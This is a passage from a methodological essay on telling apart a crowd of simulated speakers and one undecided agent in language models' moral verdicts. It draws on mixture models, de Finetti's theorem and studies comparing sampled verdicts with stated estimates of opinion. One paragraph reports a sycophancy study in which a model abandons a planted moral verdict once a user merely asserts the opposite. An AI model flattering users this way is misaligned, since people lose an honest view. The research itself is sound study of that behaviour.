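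Economists use similar formulas, called random utility models, for both cases. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) notes that the randomness may lie in one individual's assessments or in unobserved differences between people. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), economists usually picture a society of people with fixed preferences, where the only randomness is in which person is selected. The mixture reading applies that picture to a language model.

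Mazeika and colleagues also assume that the utilities of the two options vary independently. If different speakers answered in different conversations, that assumption would often be false. A speaker who strongly favours ending animal testing would probably also favour banning fur, so the two utilities would rise and fall together.

The bell curve assumption can also fail. Thurstone thought it was safe for a group unless prejudices split the group. Suppose 60 percent of simulated speakers value an end to animal testing at +1 and 40 percent value it at −1. The average is 0.2, a value no speaker holds, and the standard deviation is 0.98. If the alternative is an option that everyone values at 0, a bell curve with these figures predicts that 58 percent will choose to end testing, close to the true 60 percent. If everyone values the alternative at 0.5, the curve predicts 38 percent, but the true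 share is still 60 percent.

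## Whether verdicts alone can separate many confident speakers from one undecided agent

Thurstone's formula fits a crowd as well as it fits one wavering judge, and the same trouble affects any analysis that takes one verdict from each conversation. Let p be a speaker's probability of calling animal testing wrong. A confident critic has a p of 1, a confident defender has a p of 0, and an agent who leans slightly towards "wrong" might have a p of 0.6. If each conversation draws a speaker from some distribution of p, then

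P("wrong") = average of p

Any mixture of speakers whose average probability of giving a critical verdict is 0.6 produces the same 60/40 split of verdicts. The split could come from a crowd of certain speakers, 60 percent of them critics, from one agent whose probability is always 0.6, or from a crowd in which half the speakers have a probability of 0.8 and half have a probability of 0.4.

More conversations don't help. Each one draws its speaker independently, so the probability of any particular list of 100 verdicts with k answers of "wrong" is

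0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

for every such mixture. Data can favour one hypothesis over another only if the two give the data different probabilities, and here they never do, even after a million conversations.

Economists face the same limit. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, describes an earlier debate about how many married women had jobs. A survey taken at one moment was equally consistent with all of them having the same chance of working and with some always working and others never working. According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), economists also can't test the standard theory of choice under risk on such data without an assumption about the source of the randomness.

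### Two verdicts from one speaker

Suppose instead that each speaker answers the question twice, and that the answers are independent apart from coming from the same speaker. A speaker gives matching answers with probability p² + (1 − p)². When the average of p is 0.6, the average of this expression is

P(two verdicts agree) = 0.52 + 2 × variance of p

The rate of agreement therefore depends on how much speakers differ, which a single verdict can't show.

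| Who answers | Variance of p | Verdicts agree | "Wrong" again after "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a p of 0.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Speakers with a p of 0.9 (weight 0.625) or 0.1 (weight 0.375) | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Certain speakers, split 60/40 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |

This is the same variance between people we used to break down the human disagreement about kidney patients. In the middle row, differences between speakers account for 0.15 of the total variance of 0.24, or 62.5 percent, and each speaker's own wavering accounts for the rest. A hundred conversations would normally be enough to tell the three rows apart, since chance would rarely move the agreement rate by more than ten percentage points.

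*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A program predicts a 50 percent chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-rays with this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the program unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per X-ray, both cases produce an even split. With two independent opinions per X-ray, the doctors disagree half the time if the X-rays are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

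### How many answers it takes to describe a crowd

Two verdicts show whether speakers differ, but they show little about what the speakers are like. An agreement rate of 0.82 fits both the crowd in the table and a crowd in which p is about 0.987 for half the speakers and about 0.213 for the other half, because p has the same average and variance in both. A third verdict barely separates these crowds. The chance of three answers of "wrong" is 45.6 percent in the table's crowd and 48.6 percent in the other, a difference that would take well over a thousand conversations to detect reliably.

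Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that 2m − 1 answers per speaker are always enough to identify a mixture of m types of speaker. They also prove that, for every m, 2m − 2 answers per speaker are too few for some mixtures. To guarantee identification, two types therefore require three answers per speaker, and ten types require 19.

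For yes-or-no questions, a counting argument shows how many answers each speaker must give. A mixture of m types has m values of p, the probability of answering "wrong", and m − 1 free weights, since the weights must add up to one. That makes 2m − 1 unknowns. If each speaker answers n times, all the relevant information is in the shares of speakers who say "wrong" 0, 1, 2, and so on up to n times. These n + 1 shares must also add up to one, so they supply n independent facts. If n is less than 2m − 1, many different crowds fit the data equally well. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) illustrates this with simulated data from two types. With only two answers per group, the estimates spread over all the values that fit the data instead of settling on the true ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the rule to repeated yes-or-no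 judgments by a language model and finds that telling two hidden states apart takes at least three judgments per item.

The rule assumes that the researcher knows an upper limit on the number of types and has enough data to measure every share exactly. Neither is likely for the speakers a language model might simulate. But separating one undecided agent from a crowd is much easier than describing the crowd. The variance of p is zero for one agent with a constant p and positive for any crowd with differing views, and two verdicts per speaker are enough to measure it.

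### De Finetti's theorem

All of this assumes that a speaker's answers are independent once p is fixed. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, showed that a weaker condition is enough. A series of answers is exchangeable if its probability depends on how many answers of each kind it contains and not on their order. De Finetti's theorem states that if a series of yes-or-no answers could continue indefinitely and is exchangeable throughout, then its probabilities are exactly those of a process that draws p once and then gives independent answers:

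P(a particular series with k answers of "wrong" out of n) = average of pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The theorem shows that the probabilities in an exchangeable conversation are the same as if it had a hidden speaker with a fixed p, but not that such a speaker exists. The undecided agent is included as the case in which p is always 0.6.

The theorem rules out an agreement rate below 52 percent for any mixture of such speakers with an average of 0.6, because a variance can't be negative. If a model's two verdicts in one conversation agreed only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because it alternated between sides, neither a crowd with fixed views nor an agent who decides afresh each time could explain it.

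Heckman used imaginary urns to set out possible explanations for people's histories, and these carry over well to conversations. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball means that an event happens, such as having a job that year. If everyone has identical urns, their histories differ only by luck, as with an undecided agent. If people have different urns whose contents never change, they are like a crowd. If drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, a person's past changes their future. If someone replaces some of the balls at random after every draw, the urn's contents drift.

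An urn that changes with each draw can produce the same pattern of verdicts as a crowd with fixed views. Suppose that every conversation starts with 9 red balls, for "wrong", and 6 black ones, for "not wrong", and that each draw adds 25 balls of the colour drawn. The chance of "wrong" is 0.6 at first and 34/40, or 0.85, after one "wrong". Two verdicts agree 82 percent of the time, exactly as in the crowd whose speakers have a p of 0.9 or 0.1. But the urn represents a single agent who starts out undecided and becomes attached to whatever it has just said. Longer conversations wouldn't reveal that there is only one agent, because draws from this urn are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the verdicts doesn't affect their probability. By de Finetti's theorem, some crowd with fixed views matches the urn at every length, although that crowd has more than two types of speaker. In Heckman's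 version, only drawing a red ball adds balls to the urn, so order matters and a long enough history can reveal the process.

The distinction matters for employment policy. If unemployment itself makes people more likely to be unemployed later, a short-term jobs programme has lasting benefits, but if some people are simply more prone to unemployment, it doesn't. Heckman found that past employment did affect the later employment of married women beyond their childbearing years. He also found that estimates greatly exaggerated this effect when they handled the differences between women badly. Researchers studying language models can also make the opposite mistake. If they ignore how earlier answers influence later ones, they will overcount the confident speakers.

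### Whether models' answers are exchangeable

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a language model's successive answers behave like draws from a fixed source. They asked whether models learn from the data in a prompt as a Bayesian reasoner would, by updating a probability distribution over possible sources. They note that whole series of predictions can identify the distribution of p, though single predictions can't.

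The test uses a requirement called the martingale property. In a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported their results, a model could predict patient 51's result directly, or first invent results for patients 51 to 99 and then predict patient 100's. The two predictions should be the same on average, because the invented results contain no new information. If they differ on average, the model's answers aren't exchangeable.

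Falck and colleagues gave models lists of 50 zeros and ones with a fixed underlying rate and let them continue the lists. Over the next 25 entries, most models stayed roughly within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 entries, models left that range more often. When the lists contained decimal numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test that described symptoms and diagnoses in words. The researchers concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian.

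The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and results from lists of random numbers may not carry over to conversations about ethics. Falck and colleagues also point out that small errors accumulate, so a model that departs from the ideal 1 percent of the time at each step has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Still, the result is a reason to limit repeated moral questions to a few per conversation. It also suggests comparing answers from different points in a conversation. If animal testing gets 60 percent "wrong" as an opening question but 75 percent as the tenth repetition, the conversation is changing the answers on average, which no fixed set of speakers can explain.

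### Verdicts on several questions

Researchers can avoid repeating a question by asking about related ones, as in the earlier example of animal testing and fur. If p and q are a speaker's probabilities of condemning the two practices, then

P(condemns both) = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q

The covariance is zero for one agent who decides each question separately with constant probabilities, and positive for a crowd with broadly consistent views about animals. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes a similar point about gambles. For many kinds of preference, we can't infer how preferences are distributed from the share of people who choose each option, but we can from records of the same people's choices across several problems.

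We can also learn something from single answers in separate conversations if they cover several overlapping comparisons. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, works out which patterns a crowd of consistent people could produce and which a single erratic person could. Suppose a model decides which of two patients should get a kidney, for each pair among patients A, B and C. It prefers A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 90 percent of the time, but A to C only 60 percent of the time. No crowd of people with fixed rankings could produce this pattern. At most 10 percent of them fail to rank A above B, and at most 10 percent fail to rank B above C, so at least 80 percent must rank A above C. A single agent who always values A most could produce it if A and C are hard to compare.

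Disagreement can also produce patterns that one kind of indecision can't. Suppose patient A beats patient B two-thirds of the time, B beats C as often, and C beats A as often. A single agent with one underlying ranking who chooses the patient it ranks higher at least half the time in every pair can't produce this cycle. Three groups of equal size can, if their rankings are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B.

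Si's theory adds assumptions to these examples, such as that a person in the crowd chooses more consistently when the options are further apart in value. In an experiment with snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 percent of the time. A single person who chose this way would have preferred KitKat to fruit snacks at least 84 percent of the time. But a group of people with four different fixed rankings could produce all three figures. Si's other data set was about which images look alike, and in both sets, differences between people explained the choices better than the difficulty of the comparisons did.

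The method depends on what we assume about each chooser. The kidney pattern rules out a crowd whose members have fixed rankings, but a crowd whose members also find some comparisons difficult could produce it. Many other patterns fit both explanations. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found almost no circular preferences in large models, but most crowds don't have any either.

### What makes two verdicts come from the same speaker

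A researcher can get two verdicts from the same human speaker by going back to the same person, but a language model has no equivalent. Each new conversation samples a speaker again, so two conversations can't be relied on to give verdicts from the same one. Within one conversation, only the transcript could preserve a speaker from one answer to the next, as the experiments with secret numbers showed, and the transcript includes the earlier verdict. Any test for a lasting speaker therefore also tests how strongly the model sticks to what it has written.

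Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how seeing its own first answer to a factual question affects whether a model changes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from another, fictitious model. The second prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible.

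When its first answer about a city's latitude was hidden, Gemma changed that answer more often the less confident it had been to begin with. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. By the formula for agreement, that would wrongly suggest a crowd of speakers who were each certain of the latitude. Just seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

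The model does more than copy its earlier answers. In another experiment, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers displayed the wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model corrected this answer 74.5 percent of the time but changed its own answers only 8.8 percent of the time. Because it can't check a moral verdict the way it can check whether a number is even, an earlier verdict might influence it more strongly.

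Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) from 30 lines of open models on moral questions. They used 240 short accounts of something a person had done. For each account, they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, making it "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then made a remark and asked for a second verdict. In the neutral condition, the user said they had been looking at the question again that evening.

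We can use their neutral condition to estimate how much of a spread comes from lasting speakers. For the crowd with a p of 0.9 or 0.1, the chance of "wrong" is 0.85 after a verdict of "wrong" and 0.225 after "not wrong". The difference, 0.625, equals the fraction of the variation that lies between speakers. It would be 0 for one agent with a constant p and 1 for a crowd of certain speakers. At the end of the first stage of pre-training, a model called OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46. Averaged over both plantings,

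probability of abandoning = ½ − ½ × difference

so the difference was only 0.08. If we ignore any pull towards consistency, about 8 percent of the variation came from lasting differences between speakers, and with such a pull the figure would be lower still.

That result counts against the mixture reading for a model that has only learned to predict text, the kind the reading should fit best. But it comes from one small model, which may have failed to infer much about a speaker from one word. A user who asks a question again may also be inviting a change of mind.

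A speaker who keeps a verdict isn't necessarily confident in it either. In one account, the narrator put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend was deathly allergic to nuts. Hermes-3, a post-trained model, abandoned the planted verdict with a probability of 0.12 after the neutral remark, and 0.94 after the user expressed the opposite opinion without giving a reason.

### Controls for consistency

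Four controls would make verdicts from a shared conversation more informative:

- **Plant arbitrary answers.** A researcher could plant the model's choice between two meaningless symbols, alongside planted moral verdicts. Few speakers would have a lasting view about the symbols, so the tendency to repeat that choice estimates the pull towards consistency. Only persistence beyond that level would point to speakers with moral views.
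- **Establish the speaker without a verdict.** The model could first write a paragraph about something else, such as how it would spend a free day. The researcher would save the text and sample many separate verdicts on animal testing from that point, so that no verdict could influence another. If the share of "wrong" varied widely between saved texts, the texts would have revealed different speakers. The estimate would be a minimum, because a paragraph about a free day may leave the speaker's moral views open.
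- **Ask about views that go together only socially.** Americans' party allegiance predicts their views on fur and also on many matters that have nothing to do with animals. A crowd drawn from that population should show the same pattern within a conversation. An undecided agent has no obvious reason to, and neither has a model that merely avoids contradicting itself.
- **Change the order and the distance.** Asking about fur before animal testing should give the same share of each pair of verdicts as the opposite order. Agreement between the first and tenth answers should match agreement between the first and second. If it is lower, the speaker may be drifting, like the urn whose balls somebody keeps replacing.

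Comparing average verdicts isn't enough to separate a crowd of confident speakers from one undecided agent, because both can produce the same averages whether questions are asked together or separately. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about patients whose behaviour had contributed to their illness, once with all the questions in a shared conversation and once with each question on its own. The shared conversation made models slightly more likely to hold patients responsible, but it didn't create any of the study's main patterns. That is reassuring about the average ratings, but a test to separate the two explanations would have to compare how answers vary together within each conversation.

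### Pairs of answers from different people

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) also uses pairs of answers, but to have a model estimate how well it has learned the distribution of human answers. If a model predicts that 60 percent of people will call an act wrong, it may have learned that people divide 60/40. Or it may be unable to tell whether nearly everybody condemns the act or nearly everybody accepts it. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish these cases, because 60 percent is the best prediction in both.

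Their method has four steps:

1. Collect two answers to each question from two people chosen at random.
2. Train a model to predict the first person's answer from the question, and the second person's answer from the question and the first answer.
3. For a new question, take the model's probability for an answer. Then present that answer as if a person had given it, and see how far the probability rises for the next person.
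4. Multiply the rise by the original probability. The result estimates the variance of the true human share around the model's prediction.

The name comes from an analogy with students. Somebody who doesn't know the answer to a question benefits from looking at a neighbour's paper, and an expert doesn't. A model that knows people split 60/40 on animal testing learns nothing from one person's "wrong", so its prediction for the next person remains 0.6 and the estimated variance is zero. Suppose instead that the model thinks the human share is either 90 percent, with probability 0.625, or 10 percent, with probability 0.375. One "wrong" makes 90 percent more likely and raises the prediction to 0.85. The estimated variance is

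0.6 × (0.85 − 0.6) = 0.15

The numbers and algebra are the same as for the crowd with a p of 0.9 or 0.1, but what the covariance measures depends on who gives the two answers. It measures how much speakers differ if both answers come from the same speaker, and the model's uncertainty about the human split if they come from different people. Suppose a population divides 60/40, each person is certain of their answer, and the model has no uncertainty about the split. Two answers from one person will always agree, while answers from two random people will agree 52 percent of the time.

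Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs assigned a given probability occur at that rate. The variance also gives a margin of error. If it is 0.0005, the true human share is within 10 percentage points of the prediction for at least 95 percent of such questions.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on small, ambiguous photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. Their best model estimated the share of people who chose each label and predicted that the average squared error of these estimates, summed over the ten labels, would be 0.054. The actual error was 0.052. A standard alternative, which trains eight networks and measures how much they differ, predicted an error of 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled pictures, the eight networks still predicted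 0.014, but their error rose to 0.148. Ahdritz and colleagues also extended the theory from pairs of answers to any number of answers per question. More answers give more information about the possible human splits, as they do with speakers.

The method would suit moral questions with many human verdicts, such as the Reddit dilemmas with about 32 judgments each. It could show whether a model that predicts 60 percent has learned that people disagree about a dilemma. It wouldn't show whether the model itself is undecided, because the model learns to predict other people's verdicts rather than give its own. Showing the model an answer is also a useful test only after the training with pairs. An ordinary chat model may say "wrong" more often after being shown that somebody else did because it defers to other people's opinions, regardless of what it has learned about the human split.

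### Iterative prompting

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) applies the same idea to models without special training. In its iterative prompting procedure, the researchers ask a question, add the model's answer to the prompt as a possible answer, and ask again. If real answers to a question don't depend on each other, a model that matched their distribution would answer the same way with or without the addition. The more the model's answers depend on earlier ones, the further its distribution must be from the true one.

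Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested a related procedure on single words. A model that hesitates after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is correct. After "Vänern is", even a perfect model would spread its probability over many good continuations. For each likely next word, the researchers gave a small model the text with that word added, followed by the original text again. They expected a model that lacked knowledge to repeat the added word, as though it had just learned a fact. Because they had no answer key for this distinction, they used a much larger model as the standard and counted the small model's hesitation as ignorance when the larger one was confident. The procedure identified such cases better than chance, but simple classifiers using the small model's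 internal activity did considerably better.

If a model keeps its 60/40 split on a moral question after reading "wrong" several times, that fits the view that it has learned how contested the question is. A shift to 95/5 is harder to interpret. The model may have been unsure how people divide, may have inferred that a critic is speaking, or may be repeating the prompt. An undecided agent could also shift because it treats other people's verdicts as evidence about what is right. Iterative prompting assumes that true answers are independent and that any dependence comes from ignorance, but this assumption fails when one speaker answers the same moral question several times.

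### An agent who draws a moral theory

Even with perfect controls and unlimited data, some forms of indecision produce exactly the same verdicts as a crowd. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a moral theory that gives animals' suffering the same weight as people's, and 0.4 in a theory that gives it none. At the start of each conversation, the agent draws one theory with these probabilities and applies it until the conversation ends. For any list of questions, the probability of its verdicts v₁ to vₙ is

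P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Σ credence in theory × P(v₁ | theory) × … × P(vₙ | theory), summed over the theories

Now suppose that 60 percent of the speakers in a crowd are certain of one theory and 40 percent are certain of the other. Replacing "credence in theory" with "share of speakers" in the formula gives the probability of the crowd's verdicts. The numbers are the same, so every possible series of verdicts is as probable for the crowd as for the agent. If the first theory condemns animal testing, fur and factory farming and the second accepts them, the agent and the crowd will each condemn all three in 60 percent of conversations and accept all three in the other 40 percent. Asking more questions, changing their order or collecting 2m − 1 answers per speaker can't distinguish the agent from the crowd. Arguments for the verdicts can't either, if the agent gives the reasons that its chosen theory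 supplies.

Most undecided agents wouldn't behave like this. An agent who always gave the verdict it thought more likely to be right would condemn all three practices every time. One who drew a theory separately for each question would condemn both animal testing and fur only 36 percent of the time. Verdicts from a shared conversation can distinguish both agents from the crowd, so they can rule out particular kinds of indecision, but not indecision in general.

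Changing the prompt can distinguish the agent from the crowd only if we also assume something about how each responds to the change. For instance, a sentence about the speaker's diet might change which member of the crowd is speaking, but it could also change the agent's credences if the agent takes the diet as a reason to favour one theory. The agent and the crowd could also differ in answers that aren't verdicts. If the agent applies its chosen theory only when it judges an act, it could still report being 60 percent confident that animal testing is wrong, whereas each member of the crowd would report being certain.

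## Asking a model how people disagree, compared with sampling its own verdicts

A model that calls animal testing wrong in 60 of 100 conversations can also estimate what share of Americans would call it wrong. The two figures should match if the spread of the model's verdicts mirrors human disagreement, but they need not match if the spread comes from the model's own indecision.

### Three prompts

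Studies often treat three different prompts as interchangeable:

- **The verdict prompt** asks the model whether animal testing is wrong.
- **The random-person prompt** tells the model to answer as one person picked at random from a stated population.
- **The estimate prompt** asks what share of that population would give each verdict.

Repeating the verdict prompt or the random-person prompt produces a set of answers, and the frequency of each answer can be counted. With the estimate prompt, the model states the percentages itself in a single reply, such as 60 percent "wrong" and 40 percent "not wrong".

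| Reading | Sampled verdicts and the estimate | Sampled verdicts and random-person answers |
|---|---|---|
| Indecision | Match only by coincidence, or because people divide on the questions that are hard to decide | Differ, since the random-person prompt doesn't ask for the Assistant's view |
| Mixture | Match if the simulated speakers resemble the stated population | Similar, if the verdict prompt also leaves the speaker open |
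| Contestedness | Match | Match |
| Noise | Differ, since an estimate doesn't require choosing one word or option | Similar, with the same pull towards a word or position |

The predictions about random-person answers assume that the model imitates a random draw. It might instead give its best guess of what the person would say. Like the agent who cares only about being right, it would then give the majority answer every time, even if its estimate of the split were exact.

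### Where the comparison comes from

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these ways of getting a distribution from a model. They asked five chat models to reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats or the citizens of a country, on political and cultural questions and on which books people would like to read. They scored the results by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance between a 60/40 split and a 90/10 split is 0.3.

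GPT-4's written estimates differed from the human shares by 0.229 on average, while the probabilities it gave to the answer letters differed by 0.550. Giving every option an equal share would have given a difference of 0.363, so the answer probabilities were less accurate than a guess that used no information about the group.

Meister and colleagues told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models gave to the two answers were often far from the stated odds, but the models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips. A model has no opinion about such a coin, so a gap between what it can state and what it samples can arise without any view of its own.

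### Five ways to build a distribution of moral ratings

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the comparison to moral judgments. They used 144 short scenarios. Half came from earlier studies, and half were new versions that changed something morally relevant, such as how much harm a person caused or whether they intended it. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rated scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

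The researchers built distributions for four models in five ways:

- **Repeated sampling:** the model gave its own rating 500 times at a temperature of 1.
- **Proportions:** the model estimated the share of participants who would choose each of the nine ratings.
- **Mean and SD:** the model estimated the participants' average rating and standard deviation, and the researchers drew ratings from a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale.
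- **Expanded:** the model also estimated how lopsided the distribution was, how heavy its tails were and whether it had two peaks.
- **Hybrid:** the researchers averaged the distributions from the proportions and from the mean and SD.

The table gives two distances from the human ratings for each method, and lower is better for both. The first is the total variation distance. The second is the earth mover's distance, the average number of scale points ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

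| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.63 / 1.16 | 0.61 / 1.22 |
| Proportions | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 | 0.42 / 1.32 |
| Mean and SD | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 1.02 | 0.33 / 0.80 |
| Expanded | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 0.86 | 0.44 / 0.86 |
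| Hybrid | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.39 / 1.15 | 0.33 / 0.90 |

Asking GPT-5 for proportions cut both distances roughly in half. The weaker models were less able to state nine shares at once. Qwen3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Its proportions and those of GPT-3.5 were both worse than repeated sampling by earth mover's distance. Asking for an average and a standard deviation worked better for these two models, even though a single bell curve can't represent a population split into two camps.

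The sampled ratings matched the average human rating much better than they matched the spread around it. GPT-5's own ratings correlated with the participants' average ratings at 0.97. The participants' standard deviation was about 1.35 points on a typical scenario. If their ratings followed a bell curve, a model that gave the exact human average every time would have an earth mover's distance of about 1.1 from theirs. The distance for GPT-5's 500 samples was no lower.

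As with the Reddit dilemmas, these distances rule out a close match between sampled verdicts and human opinion but not a weaker relationship.

### Confidence and predicted disagreement

Dillion and colleagues also asked the three GPT models to rate their confidence in their own moral ratings from 1 to 7. GPT-5's stated confidence was lower for scenarios where people's ratings varied more (r = −0.44). Its estimates of the standard deviation of human ratings correlated with the real values at 0.53. The estimates therefore partly predicted which scenarios would divide people, but they accounted for only about 28 percent of the variance in disagreement across scenarios.

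The link between GPT-5's confidence and human variation could arise because the model is undecided about the same cases as people, or because of the order of the questions. The model rated the scenario, estimated how confusing people would find it, made two estimates of how much their ratings would vary, and then gave its confidence. Its predictions of human disagreement were already in the text, so it may have given a confidence level to fit them. Asking about confidence in a separate conversation would remove this influence.

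GPT-5's confidence had almost no correlation with its error, measured as the distance between its rating and the human average (r = −0.02). GPT-4o mini was slightly more confident when its error was larger (r = 0.20). Dillion and colleagues consider this poor calibration. That is fair if the rating is meant to predict the average person's judgment, but the researchers asked the model how ethical the scenario was, and someone can have good reason to be confident in a moral view that most people reject. GPT-5's confidence was a better guide to the accuracy of its estimated proportions, with correlations of −0.33 to −0.40 between confidence and the three measures of distance.

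People's ratings can also vary because a scenario is hard to understand. The researchers asked participants to judge the clarity of 60 scenarios from another study, including one about someone who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". That study's reworded scenarios were more confusing than the originals, and their ratings had a higher average standard deviation (1.66 compared with 1.30). GPT-5 was very good at predicting how confusing people would find scenarios (r = 0.81). A model could therefore correctly predict a wide spread of human ratings because it detected a badly written question, even if the question wasn't morally contested.

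### Answering as a random participant

For their other data set, Dillion and colleagues used 38 questions about family life and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which polls representative samples of adults. The data covered 32 countries and appeared after the training cutoffs of the two models tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. For repeated sampling, they told the model to answer as "one randomly selected participant" from the survey sample, whereas on the moral scenarios they had asked for the model's own rating.

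The table shows the total variation distance for the pooled sample from all countries, on the 36 questions with fixed options.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling as a random participant | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Personas based on real participants | not tested | 0.37 |
| Mean and SD | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Expanded | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |

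GPT-4.1 estimated quite accurately what share of a sample of people gave each answer, but its error was four times as large when it was told to answer as a random member of that sample. Repeated sampling was also the worst method within individual countries. For GPT-4.1, the hybrid method had the lowest earth mover's distance in 21 countries, and asking for proportions had the lowest in the other 11.

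The family questions produced a gap at least as large as the moral scenarios did, without asking for the model's view. So the gap on the moral scenarios may not be fully explained by GPT-5 giving its own view in its ratings and describing other people in its estimates. On the family questions, GPT-4.1 may have guessed the majority answer, failed to randomise properly or let the Assistant's opinions override the instruction. Any of these could also have contributed to the gap on the moral scenarios.

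In the persona method, Llama received the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of neighbourhood of 500 real participants per country, and answered as each of them. This recovered part of the spread, but less than direct estimates did. Its answers also predicted individuals poorly, correlating at only 0.28 with the participants' own.

The moral scenarios lacked a random-person prompt and the family questions lacked a verdict prompt, so we can't subtract one gap from the other to find out how much the model's own view contributes.

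### When the most likely answers differ

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested whether the answer a model is most likely to give is also the one it estimates to be most common among people. They gave three open chat models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. For each question, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters and separately asked it to write out its estimated distribution of people's answers.

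When the models had to answer for a particular country, their most likely answer letter differed from the answer with the largest share in their written estimate on 37 percent of questions. With no country specified, the figure was 38 percent. Neither prompt simply asked for the model's own verdict. The version without a country included an instruction to simulate an answer, and the version with one described "a typical respondent", which encourages the model to give the most common answer rather than a random person's.

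The written estimates matched the shape of the human distribution better than the answer probabilities did, but they were not clearly better at identifying the most common human answer. Liu and colleagues gave full marks for the right option and partial marks for a nearby one. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.799 with its answer probabilities and 0.809 with its estimates, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.813 with its answer probabilities and 0.791 with its estimates.

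The models' written estimates were flatter than the human answers, while their answer probabilities were much more concentrated. On an entropy scale from 0 to 1, where higher means flatter, the human answers within a country averaged 0.77, the written estimates averaged 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51.

These entropies come from prompts that named no country, which might explain some of the flatness. If one country splits 90/10 and another 10/90, each has an entropy of 0.469, but the two together split evenly and have an entropy of 1. An estimate for the whole world should therefore be flatter than a typical country's answers. But the pattern persisted when Liu and colleagues tested six models on three other sets of survey questions, using prompts that named groups. The average entropy was 0.32 for the models' answer probabilities, 0.85 for their estimates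 and 0.75 for people.

### The Mongolia problem

A flat estimate can score well while containing little information. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used only written estimates in an earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, and were surprised by how closely DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in Mongolia. They suggested that the model had learned about the country indirectly, perhaps from regional media. In *Speak vs. Know*, Mongolia ranked second of the 66 countries and regions for OLMo-3.1-32B, although that model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

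The score behind these rankings is

alignment = 1 − average of [earth mover's distance / (number of options − 1)]

so 1 is a perfect match. Mongolians divide fairly evenly among the options on many questions, which means that an even guess will be close to their answers whatever the question is about. The table compares the models' estimates with a guess that gives every option the same share.

| Estimate | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
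|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.879 | 0.783 | 0.905 |

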